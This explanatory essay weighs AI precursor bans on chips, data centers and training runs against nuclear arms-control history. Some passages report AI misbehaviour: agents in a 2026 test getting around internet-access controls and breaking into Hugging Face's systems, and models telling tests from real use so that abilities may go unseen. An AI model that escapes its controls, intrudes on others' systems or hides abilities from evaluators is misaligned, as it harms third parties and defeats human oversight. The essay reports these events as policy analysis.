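# Banning the early steps of AI development when harm would outrun detection

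## Why ban an early step instead of the harm itself?

A precursor ban prohibits an activity that has to come before a harm, rather than the harm itself. Nuclear agreements have long worked this way, limiting the making of bomb material as well as bombs. AI policy proposals would restrict amassing AI chips, building large data centers and training models above a set amount of computing. These activities are harmless in themselves. The case for restricting them is that some of the harm AI might do is permanent, and if a rule covered only the harm, an offender could cause it before anyone else knew.

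The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives two examples of acts or events that nobody could reverse. One is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence up to December 2025, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones. The other example is a developer publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This has happened many times, and the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. A court might fine a company for publishing a dangerous model, but the copies would stay in circulation.

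### The steps from chip factory to harm

Building an advanced AI system starts with hardware that very few firms can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Buyers install the finished chips, often by the thousand, in data centers that need a lot of power and cooling.

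A developer trains a model in a data center by running it through very large amounts of data. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights. The developer then trains the model further, usually with much less computing, to sharpen particular skills or habits. This second stage is called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

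Inference means running a finished model to get answers or work from it. The developer's own staff usually do this first, when they test the model and use it in their research before any public release. The last steps are dangerous behavior, by the model or by a person using it, and the harm that follows. These steps can overlap, since a model can behave dangerously while its developer is still training or testing it. Steps near the factory are called upstream, and those near the harm downstream. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* lists three uses of chips, which are research, training and inference. All three run on AI chips, so an observer who has found a busy data center does not yet know which step is under way.

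Proposals for bans use two units, FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, though real performance can differ from the specifications. Because FLOP measure total computation and H100-equivalents measure capacity, a small cluster can reach a large FLOP total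 if it runs for long enough.

### When a rule comes too late

Four quantities decide whether a ban gives useful warning. Harm time runs from the start of the banned act to irreversible harm. Detection time runs from the same starting point until others know of the act with enough confidence to do something about it. Response time is what they then need to stop the act or undo it. The warning margin is what remains:

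warning margin = harm time − detection time − response time

A ban gives useful warning only if the margin is above zero.

Suppose a treaty forbids its members to use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, against another country's power grid. A member that breaks the treaty can do permanent damage within 2 days. The others need 9 days to establish what happened and who did it, and another 14 to agree on a response and carry it out, so the margin is 2 − 9 − 14 = −21 days. Until the day of the attack, every member has obeyed the treaty, so inspectors would have no violation to find. Punishment on day 23 might discourage the next offender, but it can't undo the damage.

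Now suppose the members move the ban back one step, to the training run that gives the agents their skill, and this run takes 40 days. Harm time, now counted from the start of the run, becomes 42 days. If detection and response take as long as before, the margin is 42 − 9 − 14 = 19 days.

The margin depends on how quickly inspectors find a violation. They may well take longer to find a secret training run than an attack on a power grid, because a training run has no victims to raise the alarm. If they need 28 days, the margin falls to zero. Banning the early step also doesn't help against a member that trained its model before the treaty began, or stole one, because that member can skip the banned step.

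| Case in the invented treaty | Harm time (days) | Detection time (days) | Response time (days) | Warning margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the agents | 2 | 9 | 14 | −21 |
| Ban on the training run | 42 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Ban on the training run, slower detection | 42 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Ban on the training run, offender already has a trained model | 2 | 9 | 14 | −21 |

Writers on AI treaties have reached similar conditions. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", a phrase with a history in nuclear control. Early means that others learn of a breach before the offender gains any meaningful advantage, and reliable means that they are very likely to learn of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements resting on verification alone become unstable and dangerous if breaking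 the rules for even a short time could let one party do catastrophic damage, or win a decisive advantage, before others could respond. It proposes having the chips enforce the rules. A precursor ban addresses the same problem but leaves enforcement to governments and tries to give them more time.

The closest published relative of the warning margin comes from economics. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only when

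D + ℓ < T

where D is the delay before detection, ℓ the delay before the leader has restarted its own program, and T the time the follower needs to catch up. (If the pause is due to end sooner than D + ℓ, the leader is exposed only until then.) With T as harm time, this is the condition that the warning margin be above zero, although the harm in Gan's model is a lost lead and not a catastrophe.

The model includes two things that the simple subtraction leaves out. First, harm time can shrink even while everyone complies, because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. T falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months a year later, so inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would be in time at first but too late a year later. Second, detection is uncertain. In Gan's baseline case, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating unattractive,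 but an offender who cheated anyway would escape discovery about 68 percent of the time. A ban can therefore deter most offenders without giving dependable warning of the one who tries. Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any real country.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Detection lagged behind the act in a 2026 case. During internal tests by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed within days and disclosed the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it did not yet know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own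 side on July 19. The next day, it concluded that this activity was likely related to the intrusion, informed Hugging Face and took its first containment measures. It told the public on July 21.

It took nine days from the start of the intrusion for anyone to learn whose agents were probably behind it, and by then the intrusion had been over for a week. Counting from July 8, when the agents first got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, it took twelve days. The victim knew that something had happened well before it knew who was responsible, and a government that wanted to stop an offender would need to know both.

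Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the same incident report, in which OpenAI dates an earlier alert to June 27, two weeks before the intrusion. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made fixes, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, a day before the agents got out. Detection time therefore has to run until people are confident enough to act, not just until the first alarm.

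It is hard to say how far the case carries over to a treaty. OpenAI owned the machines and the logs, and a foreign inspectorate would normally have less evidence. But nobody at OpenAI was watching for breaches of a ban, and a body with that single duty might well have acted on the June alert. Hugging Face could also repair the damage by rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, so the case is evidence about lag, not irreversible harm.

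### What makes a good precursor

To be worth banning, an early step should be necessary to the harm, slow, and visible.

The banned step should be necessary for the harm, because an offender will take any route around it, as the member with a stolen model did in the invented treaty. For now, large amounts of computing are necessary at least for building the most advanced models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computing used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

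Harm time runs from the start of the banned act to the harm, so it is longer when the steps along the way are slow. If building data centers is banned, harm time includes construction and every step after it. The fastest frontier data center to date took about four months to build, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

The steps of AI development differ most in how visible they are, and more visible steps can be detected sooner. Large clusters of chips occupy buildings and draw power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. The finished model is even harder to judge from outside. The board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, and the Safety Report adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability pass unnoticed. A treaty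 that banned "dangerous models" outright would depend on those tests. Inference is no easier to police, because it needs relatively few chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to have high confidence that nobody was running a forbidden model.

Physical precursors also allow a faster response, an advantage the three properties do not cover. The UN board calls computing "excludable" because governments can withhold hardware from an offender, which they cannot do with an algorithm already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the operator of a monitored facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point.

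Banning an earlier step has drawbacks, and they grow the further the step is from the harm. One is overbreadth, meaning that the rule also forbids harmless activity. Chips that could train a dangerous model can also serve customers or support academic research, and a rule about chips covers all of these uses. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move even clusters of about 100 H100 chips into centralized sites. The paper also discusses a staged version that would start with data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and lower the threshold to 10,000 in the next 30. This would be easier on small owners at first, but it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

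The other drawback is that the banned act is less clearly linked to the harm. Someone who uses AI agents to attack a power grid has plainly done wrong, but someone who builds a large data center without permission may be planning a catastrophe or may only be avoiding paperwork. The size of a training run doesn't settle what the model will be able to do either, because, as the Safety Report notes, new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Other governments may therefore hesitate to act on a breach at such an early step, and each day they spend arguing about what it means delays the response and uses up some of the warning time the earlier ban was meant to provide.

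## What did nuclear agreements learn about drawing the line early?

Diplomats faced the problem of rules that apply too late long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. A missile can destroy a city about half an hour after launch, so a ban on using nuclear weapons gives no useful warning. A ban on building them gives little more warning if a country can do most of the work while presenting it as a lawful activity. Since 1946, governments have therefore tried to draw the line earlier, at uranium mines, enrichment plants, stocks of bomb material and, in one treaty, radars.

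A country can easily give a lawful reason for the early steps toward a bomb, because many of them are also steps toward nuclear power. A fission bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form (or isotope) that can sustain the explosion, and an enrichment plant raises that share, to about 90 percent for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Power companies also need reactors and enriched uranium.

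### The 1946 plan to take dangerous work out of national hands

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two chairmen.

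The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started with, which most people held at the time, of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check. If nations could run their own atomic plants, the only assurance that they wouldn't suddenly convert them to make bombs would be their promise not to. Their neighbors would doubt that promise, and fear would give them a reason to start secret programs of their own.

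The consultants thought inspectors could not remove the fear because the job was too big and too unpleasant. Guarding a single diffusion plant (an early type of enrichment plant) against theft by its own government would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students worked. Few able scientists would want a career spent looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fall behind the people they were watching, and would not know to look for new kinds of factory. Resistance to foreign inspectors lasted, and a dispute over their visits helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

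The consultants instead wanted something close to the warning margin. The Acheson-Lilienthal report lists six criteria for any workable plan, and one is that it give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act alone or together. To get such signals, the consultants proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous activity, while nations and companies stayed free to do the rest.

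Under this plan, the agency's monopoly would have spared inspectors from working out what an activity was for, which can take up a large part of detection time. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine must still find out where the ore is going, but if only the agency may mine it, the opening of a mine by anyone else is, in the words of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a "red light", and nobody needs to wait for evidence of misuse. The same would have held for a reactor that makes plutonium, whatever its owner claimed to want it for.

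The Acheson-Lilienthal report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three problems facing a bomb-maker: getting raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. It therefore counted uranium mining as dangerous, although ore is several steps from a bomb, along with enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. It considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe.

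Large power reactors were a borderline case. The consultants would have left them to nations if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which is bomb material mixed with an additive that makes it unsuitable for explosives. An owner who wanted a weapon would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel, remove the additive and set up a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years and would be conspicuous. In effect, they sorted activities by how long misuse would take to cause harm and how visible it would be, and accepted light supervision where misuse would be slow and easy to see. They also worried about controlling too much, because a monopoly over everything atomic would be hard to live under and might make the plan lose its support. Even with their narrower line, the agency's own plants would have produced about half of all atomic power.

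The Acheson-Lilienthal report warned that the line between safe and dangerous would not stay fixed, and it has moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to cause concern whatever its mixture of isotopes, unless at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238. Plutonium mixed with other isotopes to make it harder to use in weapons would no longer count as safe.

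The plan failed within a year. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, added a demand that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons and destroy existing bombs first, and set up controls later. At the end of 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, 41 months after the consultants had finished. The United States detected the test from radioactive debris in the air. Since the plan never took effect, there is no record of how well its danger signals would have worked.

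### How quickly must inspectors notice missing material?

The system governments built is much closer to the one the consultants had turned down. Countries own their reactors and enrichment plants, and IAEA inspectors check that no nuclear material from them goes into weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must accept these checks, but they may enrich uranium and separate plutonium. The breach comes when a state takes material out of peaceful use, which is later than any line drawn in the 1946 plan.

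Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

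How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state already has all the necessary plants, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. Conversion time is therefore a cautious estimate of harm time, counted from diversion.

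The comparison also depends on how long a diversion might go unnoticed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), by Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, quotes an edition of the IAEA's glossary that sets goals for detection time. These are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for uranium below 20 percent. The agency may set longer goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Subtracting these goals from the 2022 conversion times gives the time left to respond.

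| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Left for response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | −23 to −20 days |
| The same, as compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | −23 to −9 days |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | −2 to 0 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year | −9 to 0 months |

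No row leaves any time. The goals are upper limits, and an inspector may arrive sooner, but an offender who knows the schedule can take the material just after a visit. Cochran checked the shortest conversion time against history and found it realistic. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the goal for such material was a month. That was too long to catch the offender before the parts were finished, and too short for diplomacy, since IAEA staff must first report to the agency's Board of Governors, which must then report to the UN Security Council. He added that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

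Cochran and his colleagues had also argued earlier that the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should fall by a factor of about eight. They estimated that skilled designers could make a 20-kiloton weapon, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, with 3 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He also explains that the IAEA's number is hard to lower because halving it would require inspectors to come about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

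At a reprocessing plant, more frequent visits might not be enough. Operators handle so much plutonium that their measurements never quite add up, and the unexplained difference is between 0.5 and 1 percent of what passes through. In Cochran's example, a pilot plant processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium. That is 800 kilograms of plutonium, so the unexplained difference is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity a year. In a commercial plant ten times as large, a state could remove a significant quantity in about a month and hide the loss among the measurement errors, much as the 1946 consultants had feared that lawful work would hide unlawful work.

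The goals can reasonably be defended. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA's stated aim is to deter diversion through the risk of early detection as well as to catch it. The conversion times also assume that a state has secretly built and tested nearly everything else, and any of those preparations might have given it away earlier. The IAEA now plans its inspections around "acquisition paths", the series of steps by which a particular state could obtain bomb material. In its 2022 glossary, "detection time" means the time available to detect a step on such a path, which is closer to harm time as the term is used here. The subtraction still shows that a line drawn at the diversion of ready bomb material cannot be relied on for warning, so any warning would have to come from an earlier step.

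### Iran and the one-year target

In the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, the US government tried to set the harm time itself. It wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period known as breakout time. Shortly before the deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, analyzed the figures in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He treated the allowed breakout time as detection time plus action time. Action time, the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance, corresponds to response time, so the target in effect required a warning margin of at least zero.

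Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, performed at best about 1 SWU a year. Breakout time, the time needed to produce one bomb's worth, is therefore 5,000 divided by the number of centrifuges, in years. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, which gives a little under seven months. The press expected the deal to allow 6,500, which would give about nine months. A full year requires a limit of 5,000, and the final agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060.

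Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the first few percent, so limiting centrifuges alone wasn't enough. Iran could have used its 9,000 centrifuges to turn its stock of 3.5 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, known as breakout, in about three months. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore also limited the stock and capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. Heinonen calculated that breakout would still take just seven to eight months with 6,500 centrifuges and only 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

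Heinonen's estimates of detection time depend on whether Iran tries to hide its activity. If it doesn't, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran secretly tampered with a declared plant, the proof would come from dust samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round at least one more. With two weeks for the board to act, the total is about three and a half months. Heinonen gave no single figure for the response, but he expected administrative delays and disputes to take several months. The table uses four months for the response.

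| Case | Harm time (months) | Detection time (months) | Response time (months) | Warning margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dash, one-year target met | 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Hidden misuse of a declared plant, one-year target met | 12 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Hidden misuse, Heinonen's own breakout estimate | 7–8 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The one-year target gave a real margin if Iran would in fact have needed a year to produce the uranium for a weapon. Under Heinonen's shorter estimate, almost no margin remains. Both estimates cover only the time to produce the uranium, and Iran would still have to build the weapon. But stopping that work would be much harder once the material had left the plant for an unknown workshop, so it makes sense to treat that moment as the deadline.

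Some ways of cheating don't fit the table. Iran could "creep out" by exceeding its limits a little at a time, so no single day would mark the start of a breach. Heinonen noted that its stock of low-enriched uranium had stayed above the level in the 2013 interim agreement without anyone treating this as a crisis. Better centrifuges would shorten harm time even if Iran obeyed every limit on numbers, and he expected newer models to be ten to twenty times as efficient.

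The hardest case was a secret plant. The 1946 consultants had seen the enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but cautioned that it was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later made small plants possible, which undermined an early line that had depended on the plants' size. Cochran quotes a calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court. The plant could be smaller still if its owners fed it uranium that a declared plant had already partly enriched.

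The deal did not last long enough to test the one-year figure. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. The exception is a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA in 2025 but has never let inspectors see. A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and calls the 2015 agreement "now-defunct".

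By November 2026, inspectors had been unable for more than a year to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts the missing uranium closest to bomb grade at 440.9 kilograms. At 60 percent enrichment, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let the inspectors back. Nobody outside Iran can now do the breakout calculation, because nobody knows the starting stock or how long a new dash would go undetected.

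Without inspectors, some nuclear activities are still easier to detect than others. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear program is peaceful without inspectors* (2026, in Arabic). He was presumably relying on satellite images and intelligence. Outsiders can watch a construction site from above, but they can't see a few hundred kilograms of uranium that someone has moved. The strikes also had a consequence that the breakout calculation leaves out. They were a response of sorts and did great damage to the program, but Iran then shut out the inspectors, whose job was to detect the next violation.

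### A radar in the wrong place

The United States and the Soviet Union drew one of their earliest lines at radars, which are far removed from a nuclear explosion. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each promised not to build a nationwide defense against the other's missiles, because a side with such a defense might have been tempted to strike first. A nationwide defense needs interceptor missiles and radars the size of large buildings to guide them, and the treaty restricted where each side could put the radars. New radars for early warning of an attack had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for directing a defense of the interior.

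*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, a staff paper that Colin Powell sent to President Reagan in the summer of 1988, explains the reasoning. Legal and policy experts across the government agreed that the limit on where large radars could be built was essential to the treaty because these radars take years to build. Starting one in a forbidden place would therefore give the other side years of notice that a nationwide defense might be coming.

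In mid-1983, American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. The United States raised the issue that autumn in the joint commission that handled disputes under the treaty, and in 1984 Reagan declared the radar a violation. The United States had detected it without inspectors, perhaps a year or two after work began and well before the radar could be switched on.

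The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The ABM Treaty did not limit radars built for that purpose, so the site would have been lawful if the answer was true. The rule about location and direction had worked like the red light of 1946, since anyone could apply it to a photograph, but the exemption for space tracking made a radar's legality depend again on what its owner meant to do with it.

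Americans disagreed about that too. In a letter attached to Powell's memorandum, twenty senators argued that the radar was probably meant to manage a missile defense in battle. They noted that it was about ten times as powerful as each radar in an earlier American design, and that its position near Soviet missile fields sacrificed at least six minutes of warning. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), which presents documents from inside the Kremlin, the CIA had concluded in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and save money. Hoffman judges this accurate, but the U.S. government did not declassify the report until 2000.

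Soviet officials knew the space-tracking explanation was false. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal reference note on December 24, 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced into the country instead of out (Katayev, 1986). He also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for space tracking and that they did not believe it.

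Moscow did not publicly admit the violation for nearly three more years. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, brought American members of Congress to the radar site, along with journalists and Thomas Cochran, who later criticized the IAEA's goals. They took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year, and Shultz replied that the radar had to be dismantled. In November, five senior Soviet officials advised holding out for concessions in return for dismantling it. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then admitted the violation to the Soviet legislature. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had himself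 signed the November 1987 advice.

The Soviet Union took six years after the radar's discovery to admit what it was. The early line still worked in one respect, because the radar was never finished and no nationwide defense followed. But the margin survived only because the radar was so slow to build and Gorbachev stopped the work. With the same delay, a forbidden facility that took two years to build would have been running for about four years by the time its owner admitted what it was.

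### What warning could not supply

The lines that looked easiest to hold were those that limited things that were scarce, slow to make and hard to mistake for anything else. In 1946, uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits lay in relatively few places. The Siberian radar was conspicuous and took long enough to build that satellites found it in time. A small centrifuge plant is much harder to spot, and a few kilograms of plutonium can go undetected within the measurement error of a busy reprocessing plant. The wording of the rule also matters. The 1946 rule would have made any mine outside the agency's control illegal, whatever its owner said, but the ABM Treaty exempted radars used for space tracking, which left room for years of argument about a radar that everyone could see.

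Even with perfect detection, a government must still decide how to respond to a violation. The central claim of *After Detection – What?* (1961), a Foreign Affairs essay by the American strategist Fred Iklé, was that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, 2009), because the political and military consequences decide whether the violator gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) called Iklé's question the fundamental question of arms control compliance. Iklé's earlier study for the research institute RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), argued that the risk of being caught deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. The study distinguished the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to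 restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further.

The United States did little in response to the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though nobody in Washington doubted the detection. According to the paper that Powell sent to Reagan, the administration had no specific military program it wished to start in reply, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Officials argued over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend the agreement. Supporters thought that if the government could not say so in this case, later governments would never do so in a less clear one. Opponents answered that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak. Washington mainly applied political pressure, by refusing to sign new strategic arms treaties until Moscow had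 dealt with the radar. It's hard to tell how much that achieved, because Gorbachev was also opening up Soviet military secrets at the time for his own reasons.

Iran faced the most severe consequences on Iklé's list, and governments still don't know where the uranium is, though they wanted the agreement to give them that knowledge. A long warning time is therefore useful only if those who receive the warning know how they will respond and have some reason to think the response will work. Baruch tried to settle the response in advance by asking that no country be able to veto punishment, but this was one of the points on which the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. Fixing a response beforehand would save months of argument after a breach, but it also gives any state that expects to be punished a reason not to sign.

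## Which steps towards dangerous AI are slow, which are visible, and who would ban them?

The things easiest to limit through nuclear agreements were scarce, slow to produce and easy to see. In AI development, the closest equivalents are chip factories and large data centers. The later steps are quicker, and outsiders can see much less of them.

Four published proposals would ban some of these steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025),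 by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Governments already have rules on some of the same steps, but these mostly require companies to report something or apply for a license, and forbid little.

### Making the chips

A ban on making AI chips would need to cover only a few companies, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory in one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale and quality. A leading chip plant takes years to build, and they think it would be too large and complex to build in secret today. They also think governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of new AI chips.

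If developers come to need less computing for a dangerous model, simpler chips might be enough, and these could come from smaller plants that a government could hide more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then the plant would be easier to find than the cluster it supplied. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not whether Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would agree to hold back some of their most valuable companies, which is probably a harder question.

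A production ban also does not cover chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A state with enough of them could continue developing AI despite the ban.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's treaty and the Pause Button paper would cap the number of chips made. Under MIRI's treaty, the coalition would mainly track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and it would stop production at any factory it could not track.

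The United States already uses the bottleneck for a narrower purpose, keeping advanced chips from certain countries, above all China. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added eight categories to its export control list and revised eight more, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These categories cover fast memory, chip-making equipment and related software. Under a further rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, chip factories and packaging firms need an American license to ship certain advanced chips to any country, unless the US government has approved or authorized the company that designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based outside Taiwan and a list of partner countries cannot get "authorized" status, which excludes Israeli firms.

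About a week after the new rule's release, the newsletter ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Governments can act fast at this step because only a few firms have to comply. But the American rules only control who gets the chips and don't limit how many the factories make.

### Amassing the chips

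Buying chips has no fixed lead time. A company can place one large order or add a few hundred chips a month, much as Iran could have exceeded its uranium limits little by little. Chips are also easy to store and move, so outsiders depend on sales records and company accounts to track them. It is easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, and a government with legal powers could do better.

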